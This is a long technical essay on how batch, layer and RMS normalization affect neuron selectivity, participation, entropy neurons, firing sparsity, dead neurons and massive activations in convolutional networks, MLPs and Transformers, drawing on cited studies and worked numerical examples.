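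After training, batch normalization uses fixed means and variances, so it would leave the second coordinate alone. During training, however, a neuron's normalized response to one image depends on the other images in the batch. If a neuron's values on a batch of four images are (3, 1, −1, −3), replacing the first image with one that gives 30 changes the neuron's normalized response to the second image from 0.45 to −0.43. A single image has much less influence in a batch of hundreds.

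With fixed statistics, batch normalization only multiplies and adds constants, so it can merge with the neuron's weights:

$$\gamma\,\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b-\mu}{s}+\beta \;=\; \Big(\frac{\gamma}{s}\,\mathbf{w}\Big)\cdot\mathbf{x} + \Big(\frac{\gamma(b-\mu)}{s}+\beta\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the fixed standard deviation. A trained neuron with batch normalization is an ordinary neuron with different weights and a different bias, so any effect on its selectivity must come from the weights learned in training. Layer normalization still acts after training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that its mean subtraction, gain and shift can be merged into neighbouring weights, but the division by each token's own standard deviation can't.

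### Batch normalization and class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network four times with batch normalization and four times without it. Many channels in the networks without batch normalization were highly class-selective. Batch normalization substantially reduced this selectivity but increased the channels' mutual information with the classes. The networks with batch normalization were also consistently more robust when channels were removed in random order.

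Selectivity can fall while information rises, as it did here, if neurons are on for more classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A neuron that outputs 1 for one class and 0 for the rest has a class selectivity index of 1 and provides 0.47 bits of information about the class. A neuron that outputs 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five has an index of only 0.38 but provides 1 bit.

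Batch normalization could encourage the second kind of neuron because it centres each neuron's preactivation on its own average. With a shift of zero and roughly symmetric preactivations, a ReLU neuron then fires on about half of all inputs. Without batch normalization, a neuron's bias can settle so low that the neuron rarely fires, which raises its selectivity index, or never fires. Morcos and colleagues found dead channels in the networks without batch normalization. The fall in selectivity may therefore come partly from changes in the neurons' thresholds rather than in the patterns they respond to. Comparing preactivations, which a threshold doesn't cut off, would help separate these two causes.

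This also affects the earlier comparison of ablation results. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks but don't mention using it in their MLP. The difference between the two rank correlations, −0.428 and 0.095, could therefore reflect normalization as well as architecture.

Amjad and colleagues trained ReLU MLPs with the same architecture in two ways, using dropout alone or dropout with batch normalization. Within single layers, selectivity predicted importance well in the networks trained with dropout alone, but only weakly in those that also used batch normalization.

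### Fewer detectors in AlexNet

Bau and colleagues added batch normalization to every convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Its accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 percent, but it had significantly fewer concept detectors. Different random starting weights probably did not cause the drop, because three repeats of the ordinary AlexNet had similar numbers of detectors.

Unlike the drop in class selectivity, this result can't easily be an effect of thresholds. Network Dissection's threshold moves with a channel's activations, so shifting or rescaling them doesn't change the channel's score unless the channel rarely fires.

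Bau and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which lets the network rotate its axes freely during training. They had found that a random rotation removed 80 percent of the unique detectors, so free rotation during training might also reduce their number.

Batch normalization partly whitens a layer's channels by setting each one's variance to 1. Suppose two uncorrelated channels have variances of 4 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give both a variance of 2.5, so the variances distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones. After batch normalization, both variances are 1 and no rotation changes them. But batch normalization doesn't remove correlations between channels, as full whitening would, so two channels with identical outputs remain identical.

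Batch normalization may make some changes of axes easier during training, but the choice of axes still matters because ReLU acts on each channel separately. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, retraining couldn't make up for rotated preactivations.

A direct test would be to rotate the activations of an AlexNet trained with batch normalization. If its axes were already no better than random ones, another rotation would leave the number of detectors unchanged. Bau and colleagues rotated only the activations of the ordinary AlexNet. The results of Morcos and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation that doesn't require any rotation, in which channels that carry information about several classes match single concepts less often.

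ResNet-152, which has batch normalization after its convolutions, had the most unique detectors of the four architectures in the same study. Batch normalization therefore doesn't prevent a network from having many detectors, but it could still reduce their number. ResNet-152 is also much deeper than AlexNet and has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer instead of 256. The ranking shows that other parts of the design can outweigh the effect of batch normalization, but the AlexNet experiment is better evidence of that effect.

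### Batch and layer normalization in the same MLP

The MLP that *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses to compare the two kinds of normalization has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learns to add two numbers modulo 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. The experimenters placed the normalization before each ReLU and measured how evenly the first hidden layer's outgoing weights are spread over its neurons:

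$$\text{participation} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{n\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Here $a_j$ is the length of neuron $j$'s vector of outgoing weights and $n$ is the number of neurons. Participation is 1 if all the lengths are equal and $1/n$ if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. Four neurons with lengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a participation of 0.5.

Outgoing weights alone can mislead about a neuron's participation, because a ReLU neuron can make up for smaller outgoing weights with larger incoming ones. The experimenters therefore computed participation in two other ways. They multiplied the length of each neuron's outgoing weights by its average activation, and they measured how much the correct answer's score changes when they remove the neuron. Deletion tolerance is accuracy averaged over random removals of between 0 and 80 percent of the neurons.

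| Normalization | Participation (outgoing weights) | Participation (weighted by activation) | Participation (ablation) | Deletion tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 0.338 | 0.417 | 0.669 |
| Batch | 0.808 | 0.735 | 0.698 | 0.805 |
| Layer | 0.356 | 0.336 | 0.307 | 0.584 |

In a standalone MLP, batch normalization spreads the computation over more neurons by every measure and makes the network more tolerant of neuron deletions. This extends one of Morcos and colleagues' findings from a convolutional network.

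Layer normalization has the opposite effect, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. Participation falls from 0.611 to 0.356 when computed from outgoing weights, but hardly changes when weighted by activation. The ablation measure and deletion tolerance both fall moderately, so the network seems to depend on fewer neurons, though the outgoing-weight measure exaggerates the change.

### The effect of the gain

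As the test with only a gain and shift suggested, the concentration under layer normalization comes mainly from the trainable gain. The full comparison changes only the first hidden layer:

| Change to the first hidden layer | Participation |
|---|---|
| Batch normalization without gain or shift | 0.996 |
| Layer normalization without a trainable gain | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| Layer normalization | 0.094 |
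| RMS normalization | 0.094 |
| Gain and shift without normalization | 0.099 |

With layer normalization in the first layer, the solution used about 26 neurons whether the layer had 64, 256 or 1,024. Without normalization, the number grew from 61 to 305. Layer normalization without the gain gives a participation close to that of an ordinary network.

The proposed explanation is that weight decay shrinks everything that scales a neuron's output, and a neuron stops participating if its gradients are too weak to counteract this. Layer normalization's gain gives each neuron one more scale that can decay. To test this, the experimenters kept layer normalization after both hidden layers but adjusted the decay of each neuron's gain and outgoing weights to match its gradients, and participation rose to 0.997.

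A simplified calculation shows why an extra scale matters. Suppose a neuron's contribution is the product of its scales, and weight decay penalises the sum of their squares. With three scales, the minimum penalty for one neuron to contribute 1 is 3, reached by setting each scale to 1. Two neurons that contribute 0.5 each have a minimum total penalty of about 3.8, so weight decay favours using one neuron. With two scales, the minimum penalty is 2 in both cases. With one scale, splitting the contribution between two neurons lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5.

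An ordinary neuron has two such scales, those of its incoming and outgoing weights, and layer normalization adds the gain as a third. Batch normalization cancels the scale of the incoming weights, so without a gain only the scale of the outgoing weights remains. This count matches the order of the results in the table, but it doesn't explain why batch normalization with a gain gave a higher participation than no normalization, since both have two scales. The explanation also relies on weight decay acting as a plain penalty, which is only roughly true with Adam.

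### How far the arithmetic result extends

Addition modulo 31 has only 961 possible inputs, and each training step used all the training examples. The results show that batch and layer normalization can have opposite effects on the same network, but the task is too small to show how often this happens elsewhere.

Other experiments in *Grokking Can Be Steered* suggest that the concentration depends heavily on the setting. An MLP trained on 1,000 MNIST images without normalization had a participation of 0.99, so batch normalization could hardly have raised it. In a language model with 30 million parameters and layer normalization, 24 percent of the MLP block neurons were nearly unused after training with Adam and an added penalty on large weights. With AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, fewer than 1 percent were nearly unused, so a language model with layer normalization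 can use nearly all its neurons.

In this MLP, layer normalization rescales the hidden neurons against each other and gives each neuron its own gain. In GPT-2 and similar Transformers, it rescales the residual stream before the MLP block, so each gain belongs to a stream coordinate that all the block's neurons receive. A small gain there weakens that coordinate for every neuron but can't switch off one neuron alone. I therefore don't expect the gain's effect in this MLP to carry over directly to Transformer neurons.

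Participation also doesn't measure selectivity, since a network can spread its computation over many neurons that are each selective. When the experimenters evened out the gradients in the network without normalization, its solution spread over nearly all the neurons, and the neurons became more specialized on average. The mean share of a neuron's input-weight power at its strongest frequency rose from 0.67 to 0.88.

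### How a Transformer neuron reads a normalized stream

A neuron in an MLP block computes its preactivation from the normalized stream:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\text{LN}(\mathbf{x})+b = \frac{(\mathbf{w}\odot\boldsymbol{\gamma})\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mu)}{\sigma} + \big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\beta}+b\big)$$

The gain multiplies the neuron's input weights and the shift adds to its bias, so researchers can fold both into the neuron. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* before they analyze a model. Comparing the input weights of different neurons requires the same step, because the raw weights don't show how strongly a neuron responds to each stream coordinate.

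Suppose a neuron's only nonzero input weight is 1, on the second of four coordinates, and that coordinate has a gain of 2. Folding the gain into the weights gives (0, 2, 0, 0). Subtracting the mean from the stream has the same effect as subtracting the weights' own mean from them, which gives (−0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5). The neuron therefore responds to all four coordinates, although it seems to read only one. For the stream (3, 1, −1, −3), its preactivation is 2 / 2.24 = 0.89. If the first coordinate rises to 30, the preactivation becomes −11.5 / 13.5 = −0.85, and the neuron's GELU activation falls from 0.73 to −0.17.

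In a real model, one coordinate has little effect on the mean, but it can dominate the standard deviation. Suppose 767 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and the last is 300. The standard deviation is about 11, so layer normalization divides the other coordinates by about 11. Massive activations can therefore change the responses of unrelated neurons.

A neuron's threshold also depends on the rest of the stream. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and its weights pick out a feature with strength 2. If the standard deviation is 1, the preactivation is 2/1 − 1 = 1 and the neuron fires. If other features raise the standard deviation to 4, the preactivation falls to 2/4 − 1 = −0.5. A selectivity score for this neuron would therefore depend on both its weights and which features usually occur together in the test texts. After training, other channels in a convolutional network with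 batch normalization can't shift a neuron's threshold this way.

### Neurons that act through the normalization scale

Some neurons seem to use this shared scale. In the last layer of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with large output weights but little direct effect on any particular token, and called them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Katz and Belinkov had noticed similar neurons and speculated that they add a constant bias to the stream.

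Stolfo and colleagues explained how entropy neurons work. In GPT-2 small, the matrix that computes a score for each token in the vocabulary gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these dimensions. Their output therefore has hardly any direct effect on the scores, but it makes the stream's vector longer, so the final layer normalization divides everything else by a larger number.

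Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the first token 87 percent. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores halve to 2, 1 and 0. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability falls to 67 percent.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its mean and measured how much the loss changed. They did this first with the normalization scale free to change, then with it held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it.

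Entropy neurons also appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The last two use RMS normalization, so the mechanism doesn't depend on subtracting the mean. In passages with repeated text, where a model can become very confident by copying what came before, entropy neurons lowered its confidence. This limits the loss when the text stops repeating.

Measures of a neuron's direct effect on the vocabulary can easily miss such neurons. An ablation detects them only if it recomputes the normalization scale instead of holding it fixed. Batch normalization with fixed statistics could not support this mechanism because its scale doesn't depend on the current input, so a neuron that wrote only to dimensions the next layer ignores would have no effect.

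### Transformers without layer normalization

If entropy neurons act only through the normalization scale, they should stop working when a model loses its normalization layers. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, first removed these layers from GPT-2 small by training it further on 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes. They replaced each token's standard deviation with a constant, the average over many tokens, which makes the normalization linear. Removing all the layers at once ruined the model, so they removed them one at a time and trained the model further between removals. They also penalized differences between tokens' standard deviations during training.

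The table compares the loss of these models with that of models that kept layer normalization and had the same amount of further training. The loss is measured on held-out text from the data set used for that training.

| Model | With layer normalization | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
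| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The differences are small, but longer training didn't eliminate them. The models were also less reliable on unfamiliar text. On a broader collection, GPT-2 XL without layer normalization had an enormous average loss because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. GPT-2 can therefore keep most of its performance without layer normalization, but this doesn't show that a model trained without it from the start would learn equally well.

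In GPT-2 medium, the same three neurons stood out as entropy neurons with and without layer normalization, because in both models they had large output weights and affected all tokens about equally. Replacing their activations with their means raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without layer normalization. This result is almost unavoidable, because when the scale is constant, output in the dimensions that the unembedding ignores can't affect the token scores. The neurons also had less effect in a model that kept layer normalization and only received further training, so training accounts for part of the decline.

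The models without layer normalization were overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons probably contributed, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for this to be the only cause.

Removing layer normalization also shows how much it can distort estimates of what one component does. A common shortcut is to calculate how a component's output changes the correct token's score while keeping the final normalization scale fixed. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 small, the shortcut's average error was 49 percent of the average true direct effect, compared with zero in the version without layer normalization. The experiment didn't measure single neurons. They usually affect the scale less, but the shortcut would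 clearly fail for entropy neurons.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. Removing layer normalization from GPT-2 small did not make these estimates more accurate. Attention and the neurons' activation functions are also nonlinear, so removing layer normalization doesn't make the whole model easy to approximate.

Another approach is to replace layer normalization with a different function. In 2025, Zhu and others proposed Dynamic Tanh, which applies $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each coordinate separately. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it turns (3, 1, −1, −3) into (0.91, 0.46, −0.46, −0.91). If the first coordinate rises to 30, its output becomes 1.00 and the others stay the same. Because the coordinates don't share a scale, entropy neurons should not be able to work in the usual way. However, a nonlinearity on each coordinate would give the residual stream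 a privileged basis, which its architecture otherwise lacks.

### Which batch normalization findings to expect in Transformers

The lower class selectivity under batch normalization is unlikely to carry over to Transformers with layer normalization. Batch normalization may lower selectivity by centring each neuron's preactivation over many inputs, whereas layer normalization normalizes each token separately. A Transformer neuron can therefore be inactive on almost all tokens. For example, OPT, which uses layer normalization, has neurons that respond almost exclusively to one to five tokens.

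There is also no good reason to expect greater robustness to ablation. In the arithmetic MLP, layer normalization made the network less robust, though mainly through a gain that works differently in Transformers. Researchers cannot predict whether detectors will be lost until they know why batch normalization causes this loss in AlexNet. Training AlexNet with layer normalization across its channels would be a useful test, because the architecture, task and concept labels could stay the same. It would also be more practical than putting batch normalization into a language model, where batch normalization performs worse than layer normalization.

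Entropy neurons, by contrast, could occur outside Transformers. A standalone MLP or convolutional network with layer or RMS normalization just before its output layer would have the same shared scale. It would also need dimensions that the output layer maps to zero. A classifier with 10 classes and 256 neurons in its last hidden layer has at least 246 such dimensions.

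## How often neurons fire, and how strongly

Normalization shifts and rescales a neuron's preactivation, so it could change how often the neuron fires. A ReLU neuron's firing rate is the share of inputs on which its output is above zero. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose output is zero on a given input. If 100 neurons have an average firing rate of 3 percent, an input activates 3 of them on average. The same average could come from 3 neurons that are always on and 97 that are dead, or from 100 neurons that each fire on their own 3 percent of the inputs, so interpreting it requires knowing how firing rates vary across neurons.

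### Firing rates before training

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied fully connected ReLU networks with random, untrained weights. On average, neurons were active on half of the inputs, with or without batch normalization. But without it, each neuron in layer 50 was either always on or always off, while with it, most neurons in that layer were active on about half of the inputs.

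Networks with and without batch normalization also differ in how often a neuron is active for both inputs in a pair. With batch normalization, this happened for a quarter of all pairs, which is how often two fair coin flips both land heads. Without it, the share rose with depth. The share would reach one half if half of the neurons were always on and the rest always off, although the average firing rate would still be 50 percent.

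This is probably because each random ReLU layer makes the activation vectors of different inputs more alike. In a very wide layer, two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0 come out with a similarity of 0.32, and the next layer raises it to 0.49. After many layers, all inputs produce nearly the same vector, so a neuron's preactivation has the same sign for all of them. Batch normalization subtracts the part that the inputs share, which leaves each neuron with a preactivation that is positive for about half of the inputs.

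A ReLU neuron that is always on only computes a weighted sum, and one that is always off contributes nothing. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that batch normalization helps a network use its nonlinearities. But they measured networks with random weights, and training changes firing rates a great deal.

### Trained Transformers fire sparsely

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) tracked the share of hidden values above zero during the training of T5-Base, a language model with ReLU in its MLP blocks. The share fell from about half at the start to an average of 2.7 percent at the end, when individual layers ranged from 1.1 to 12.0 percent. In a vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, the average was 6.3 percent. The researchers had replaced that model's usual GELU with ReLU to get exact zeros, which lowered accuracy only from 47.78 to 47.58 percent.

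They also found that in the first MLP block of a trained T5, 93.5 percent of neurons fired on fewer than a tenth of about 410,000 tokens, while a few fired on around half. Even the least active neuron fired on about four tokens, or roughly 0.001 percent, so the low average did not come from a few active neurons among many that never fired.

Larger T5 models were sparser. In a 32-layer version, many middle layers had less than 1 percent of their values above zero. Widening the MLP blocks lowered the percentage of neurons that were active but increased the total number.

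### Firing rates in other trained networks

Two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, were less sparse than the Transformers. More than 10 percent of the values were above zero in every layer, with lower rates near the output. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalization, which ResNets apply before each ReLU and MLP blocks do not. Removing it from ResNet-18 hardly changed the firing rates in most layers. Without it, the network trained only after they lowered the learning rate tenfold and added a trainable multiplier to each residual branch.

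Batch normalization therefore made a large difference in an untrained 50-layer network and little difference in a trained ResNet-18. One reason may be that ResNet-18 is shallower and has residual connections. Another may be that training can adjust the shift that follows the normalization. If a neuron's normalized preactivations follow a normal distribution, a shift of −1.28 times the gain lowers its firing rate from 50 to 10 percent.

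In the first four layers of MLP-Mixer, the parts that process each image patch separately were about as sparse as a vision Transformer. Those parts were less sparse in most later layers. In the parts that combine patches, more than half of the values were above zero. In standalone MLPs with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST digits, firing became rarer as the hidden layer grew from 32 to 131,072 neurons.

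These percentages count different things. The ResNet figures cover every position in every feature map and the T5 figures cover every token, while a standalone MLP has one value per neuron and image. If positions were independent, a channel with a 7 × 7 map that is on at 10 percent of positions would be on somewhere in more than 99 percent of images. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the true share is lower, but a channel that is on at few positions can still fire in most images.

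### Rare firing is not selectivity

A neuron that fires on only 3 percent of inputs does not necessarily respond to something specific. Li and colleagues found that few neurons were active even in vision Transformers trained on data without meaningful categories. In every layer, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons were active when the labels were random or when random pixels replaced the photographs. When every training step used new random images with new random labels, so that the network could not memorize them, about 10 to 20 percent were active in some middle layers. All these rates are far below the 50 percent at the start of training.

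They tentatively attribute the sparsity to the way training begins. Suppose the network's output is $\sum_j a_j\mathbf{v}_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the last hidden layer and $\mathbf{v}_j$ its output weights. With target $\mathbf{y}$ and half the squared error as the loss $\ell$, the slope for an active neuron is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i} = a_i\,|\mathbf{v}_i|^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{y}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$$

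While the output weights are random, the last two terms average zero. The remaining term is positive, so on average training starts by lowering the activations of neurons that are on. The argument doesn't depend on attention or on the content of the data, and it applies to any network whose last hidden layer uses ReLU. But it covers only the beginning of training, so it can't explain why trained ResNets and Transformers have different firing rates.

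A low firing rate can also inflate a selectivity score. Suppose a neuron fires at random, regardless of class and always with the same strength, on a test set of 1,000 classes with 50 images each. If it fires on half of all images, it will fire on about 36 images in its top class, compared with an average of 25 per class, and its class selectivity index will be about 0.2. If it fires on 3 percent of images, it will fire on 6 or 7 in its top class, compared with an average of 1.5, and its index will be about 0.6. A fair comparison of selectivity between a Transformer and a ResNet would therefore need a baseline with the same firing rates, such as one made by shuffling each neuron's activations between images.

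Some selective neurons must fire rarely. For example, a neuron that responds only to the word "weather" has to be off for nearly all tokens, as the token detectors in OPT are. But rare firing is not evidence that a particular neuron is selective in this way.

### Dead neurons

Voita and colleagues ran the same OPT models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text and found many dead neurons, meaning neurons that never fired. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 percent of the neurons were dead. All the layers with a substantial share of dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and the neurons that did fire in these layers fired least often. Larger models had more dead neurons.

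Their explanation is that early layers mostly represent words and short phrases, which are few enough that a large model has neurons to spare. Later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so none go unused.

A neuron that never fires on 20 million tokens may still fire on other text. A neuron that fires once per 20 million tokens on average has a 37 percent chance of staying silent throughout a sample of that size. At that rate, it would have fired about 9,000 times over the 180 billion tokens on which OPT trained. Voita and colleagues accept that some of their dead neurons may detect very rare patterns.

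Dead neurons are not a general property of Transformers. T5 had none in the block described above, even though its sample was much smaller, which should have made more neurons seem dead. T5-Base is much smaller than the largest OPT model, with 3,072 neurons per layer instead of about 37,000. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the OPT model with 350 million parameters breaks the trend in its family and has no dead neurons either. It applies layer normalization after each attention step and MLP block, while the other OPT models apply it before. Voita and colleagues suspect that this is the cause, but one model is not enough evidence to confirm it.

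Other architectures have dead neurons too. Morcos and colleagues found dead channels in convolutional networks without batch normalization. In the MLPs that Amjad and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, only about 70 of the 250 neurons in one layer seemed active.

### Gated models need a threshold

All these counts rely on ReLU's exact zeros. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely used gated design in current language models, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. SwiGLU activations are rarely exactly zero, so the firing rate depends on the threshold researchers choose for counting a neuron as firing.

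Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set the threshold separately for each vector. They keep the values with the largest magnitudes until these make up a chosen fraction $p$ of the vector's total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. Suppose six neurons have activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a total magnitude of 10. With $p$ = 0.8 the rule keeps two of them, a sparsity of 67 percent, and with $p$ = 0.9 it keeps three, a sparsity of 50 percent. A fixed cut-off of 0.1 would count all six as active, so the same vector would have a sparsity of 0 percent.

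They chose between values of $p$ by looking at performance. A model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99 percent of its original accuracy, averaged over nine language tasks. They measured it in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Within the MLP block, the hidden neurons could generally lose the largest share of their values, and larger models could usually lose more than smaller ones.

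Critical sparsity measures how many activations can be removed without much loss of performance, while ReLU sparsity counts the neurons that already output zero. The two can differ even in a ReLU network. Li and colleagues trained a vision Transformer that kept only the 128 largest of 3,072 activations in each MLP block. It reached 74.83 percent accuracy, compared with 74.85 for the ordinary version. Applying the same rule to ReLU and gated models would make their figures comparable.

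High critical sparsity doesn't show that a layer has neurons that switch on and off. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the input to the MLP block could have about as many values set to zero as the gate, or more, except perhaps in the largest models. That input is a normalized copy of the residual stream, and no activation function pushes its values towards zero. An average over nine tasks can also hide damage to a rarely used ability, much as AlexNet's overall accuracy hid large losses for single classes.

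### Extreme responses in a convolutional network

Horváth and Al-afandi (2020), in *Filtered Batch Normalization*, measured activations in a trained VGG-16 with batch normalization, before the gain, the shift and ReLU. At that point, each channel has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Every layer had values beyond 7 standard deviations, which would occur about once in 390 billion if the values followed a normal distribution.

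They then chose one channel at random from the last convolutional layer. Its activations looked normal apart from a few extreme ones. Its activation exceeded 14 standard deviations on 51 of the 50,000 test photographs, all of which showed people with masks. For this channel, the most extreme activations were a good guide to what it responds to.

They don't show everything it responds to, though. ImageNet's four mask classes have 200 test photographs in total, so at least 149 of these stayed below 14 standard deviations. These results also come from a single channel. The network's final fully connected layers had values even further from the mean, up to 140 standard deviations below it, but a large preactivation isn't always a strong response, because ReLU turns a value like that into zero in a hidden layer.

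ResNeXt-101, a residual convolutional network, had values beyond 40 standard deviations. In an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, extreme values grew during the first 2,000 steps. This suggests that the heavy tails come from learning, since an untrained network with normally distributed weights has roughly normal preactivations.

### Massive activations in language models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few values in a Transformer's residual stream are thousands of times larger than a typical value. They call a value massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

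In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur at two of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A text has at most four. The largest has a magnitude of around 2,500, compared with a median of 0.2 across all activations. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, and in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of".

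The largest activations hardly vary with the content of the text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1 percent of its size. For an ordinary coordinate, the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

The model nevertheless depends on them. The researchers fixed the massive activations at one early layer and measured perplexity (lower is better) and average accuracy on five tasks:

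| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no damage. Massive activations therefore work like constants that later layers rely on. This is an extreme case of the difference between zero and mean ablation. A researcher would conclude from zero ablation alone that these coordinates carry vital information, or from mean ablation alone that they do nothing.

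Other coordinates are large on most tokens. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found two such outlier coordinates in the language model BERT-base. They set the layer normalization's gain and shift to zero at these coordinates in all 12 layers, which changes 48 numbers. This raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while doing the same at random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Making the change after fine-tuning (further training on a task) lowered scores on a set of language tasks by 8.6 to 44.1 points, but the drop was only 0.7 to 2.9 points when it was made before fine-tuning, so the model could learn to do without these coordinates. The outliers are at different coordinates in two published copies of BERT-base, which suggests that their positions are arbitrary.

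Some vision Transformers also have massive activations. Sun and colleagues found them at fixed coordinates, but in patches that vary from image to image. In 2023, Darcet and others proposed giving these models register tokens, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, and suggested that these tokens collect information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues found instead that register tokens take on values that don't depend on the image, so they act as constants, much like massive activations.

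### Why the strongest activations can mislead

The inputs that activate the VGG-16 channel most strongly all show masks. For one of the massive coordinates in LLaMA2-13B, the strongest responses across a thousand texts would all be to first tokens, whatever the words were. A list of these tokens would show their position but not how the coordinate responds to content.

Massive values can also distort averages and correlations. In a text of 4,096 tokens, one value of 2,557 adds 0.62 to a coordinate's average, which is three times the size of a typical value. Two coordinates that are massive at the same token will have a correlation close to 1 or −1 across the text, even if they are unrelated at every other token. A method that matches coordinates by correlation would pair them.

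The VGG-16 channel feeds into a ReLU, so its counterpart in a Transformer is a hidden neuron of an MLP block. The LLaMA2 coordinates belong to the residual stream, so the contrast between masks and first tokens doesn't show that Transformer neurons are less selective than convolutional ones.

Hidden neurons can have this problem too. Voita and colleagues excluded the start-of-text marker from their search for token detectors because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single MLP block in each model. These activations appear when one coordinate of that block's input is extreme enough, and the block's output is then mostly a mixture of a few hidden neurons' output vectors. This implies that those neurons have enormous activations at the same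 uninformative tokens.

Gated neurons can reach such sizes because they multiply the outputs of two branches. If both outputs grow in proportion to the input, an input that gives 10 in each branch produces an activation of about 100, and doubling that input raises the activation to about 400. The activation of a ReLU neuron without a bias would only double.

In language models, leaving out first tokens and punctuation removes most of the problem. This is harder in vision Transformers, where the affected patches vary. A more general check is to compare a unit's largest values across many inputs. If those values are nearly identical, as in LLaMA2-13B, they probably don't depend on the content of the input.

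### What causes the extremes in Transformers

One explanation for massive activations involves attention heads, which often give most of their weight to the first token because the weights must sum to one. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards most attention goes to the tokens that have them. Sun and colleagues also trained models in which each head had an extra trainable key and value that could receive the surplus attention. These models didn't develop massive activations.

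In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found neither massive activations nor heavy attention to the first token in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with a similar trainable addition. Some coordinates were still unusually large at nearly all tokens, as in BERT. Attention therefore explains large values at a few tokens much better than large values at most tokens.

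For the latter, Qiu and colleagues propose outlier-driven rescaling, in which a large coordinate makes normalization shrink all the others. In the earlier example with one coordinate of 300, normalization divides every coordinate by about 11, which leaves the large one at more than 27. But in the models they studied, the gains at outlier coordinates were tiny, for example 0.006 where 1 is typical. A gain of 0.006 reduces the large value to less than 0.2. The large coordinate then contributes little itself but determines the size of the others, much as entropy neurons do before the final layer.

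If this is right, a model should perform worse when it can't produce outliers. Qiu and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion parameters and capped the values in its residual stream. A cap of 1,000 slightly raised the final loss, and training failed with a cap of 100 or 10. Replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh, which acts on each coordinate separately, reduced the largest value from 6,000 to 73 but raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216.

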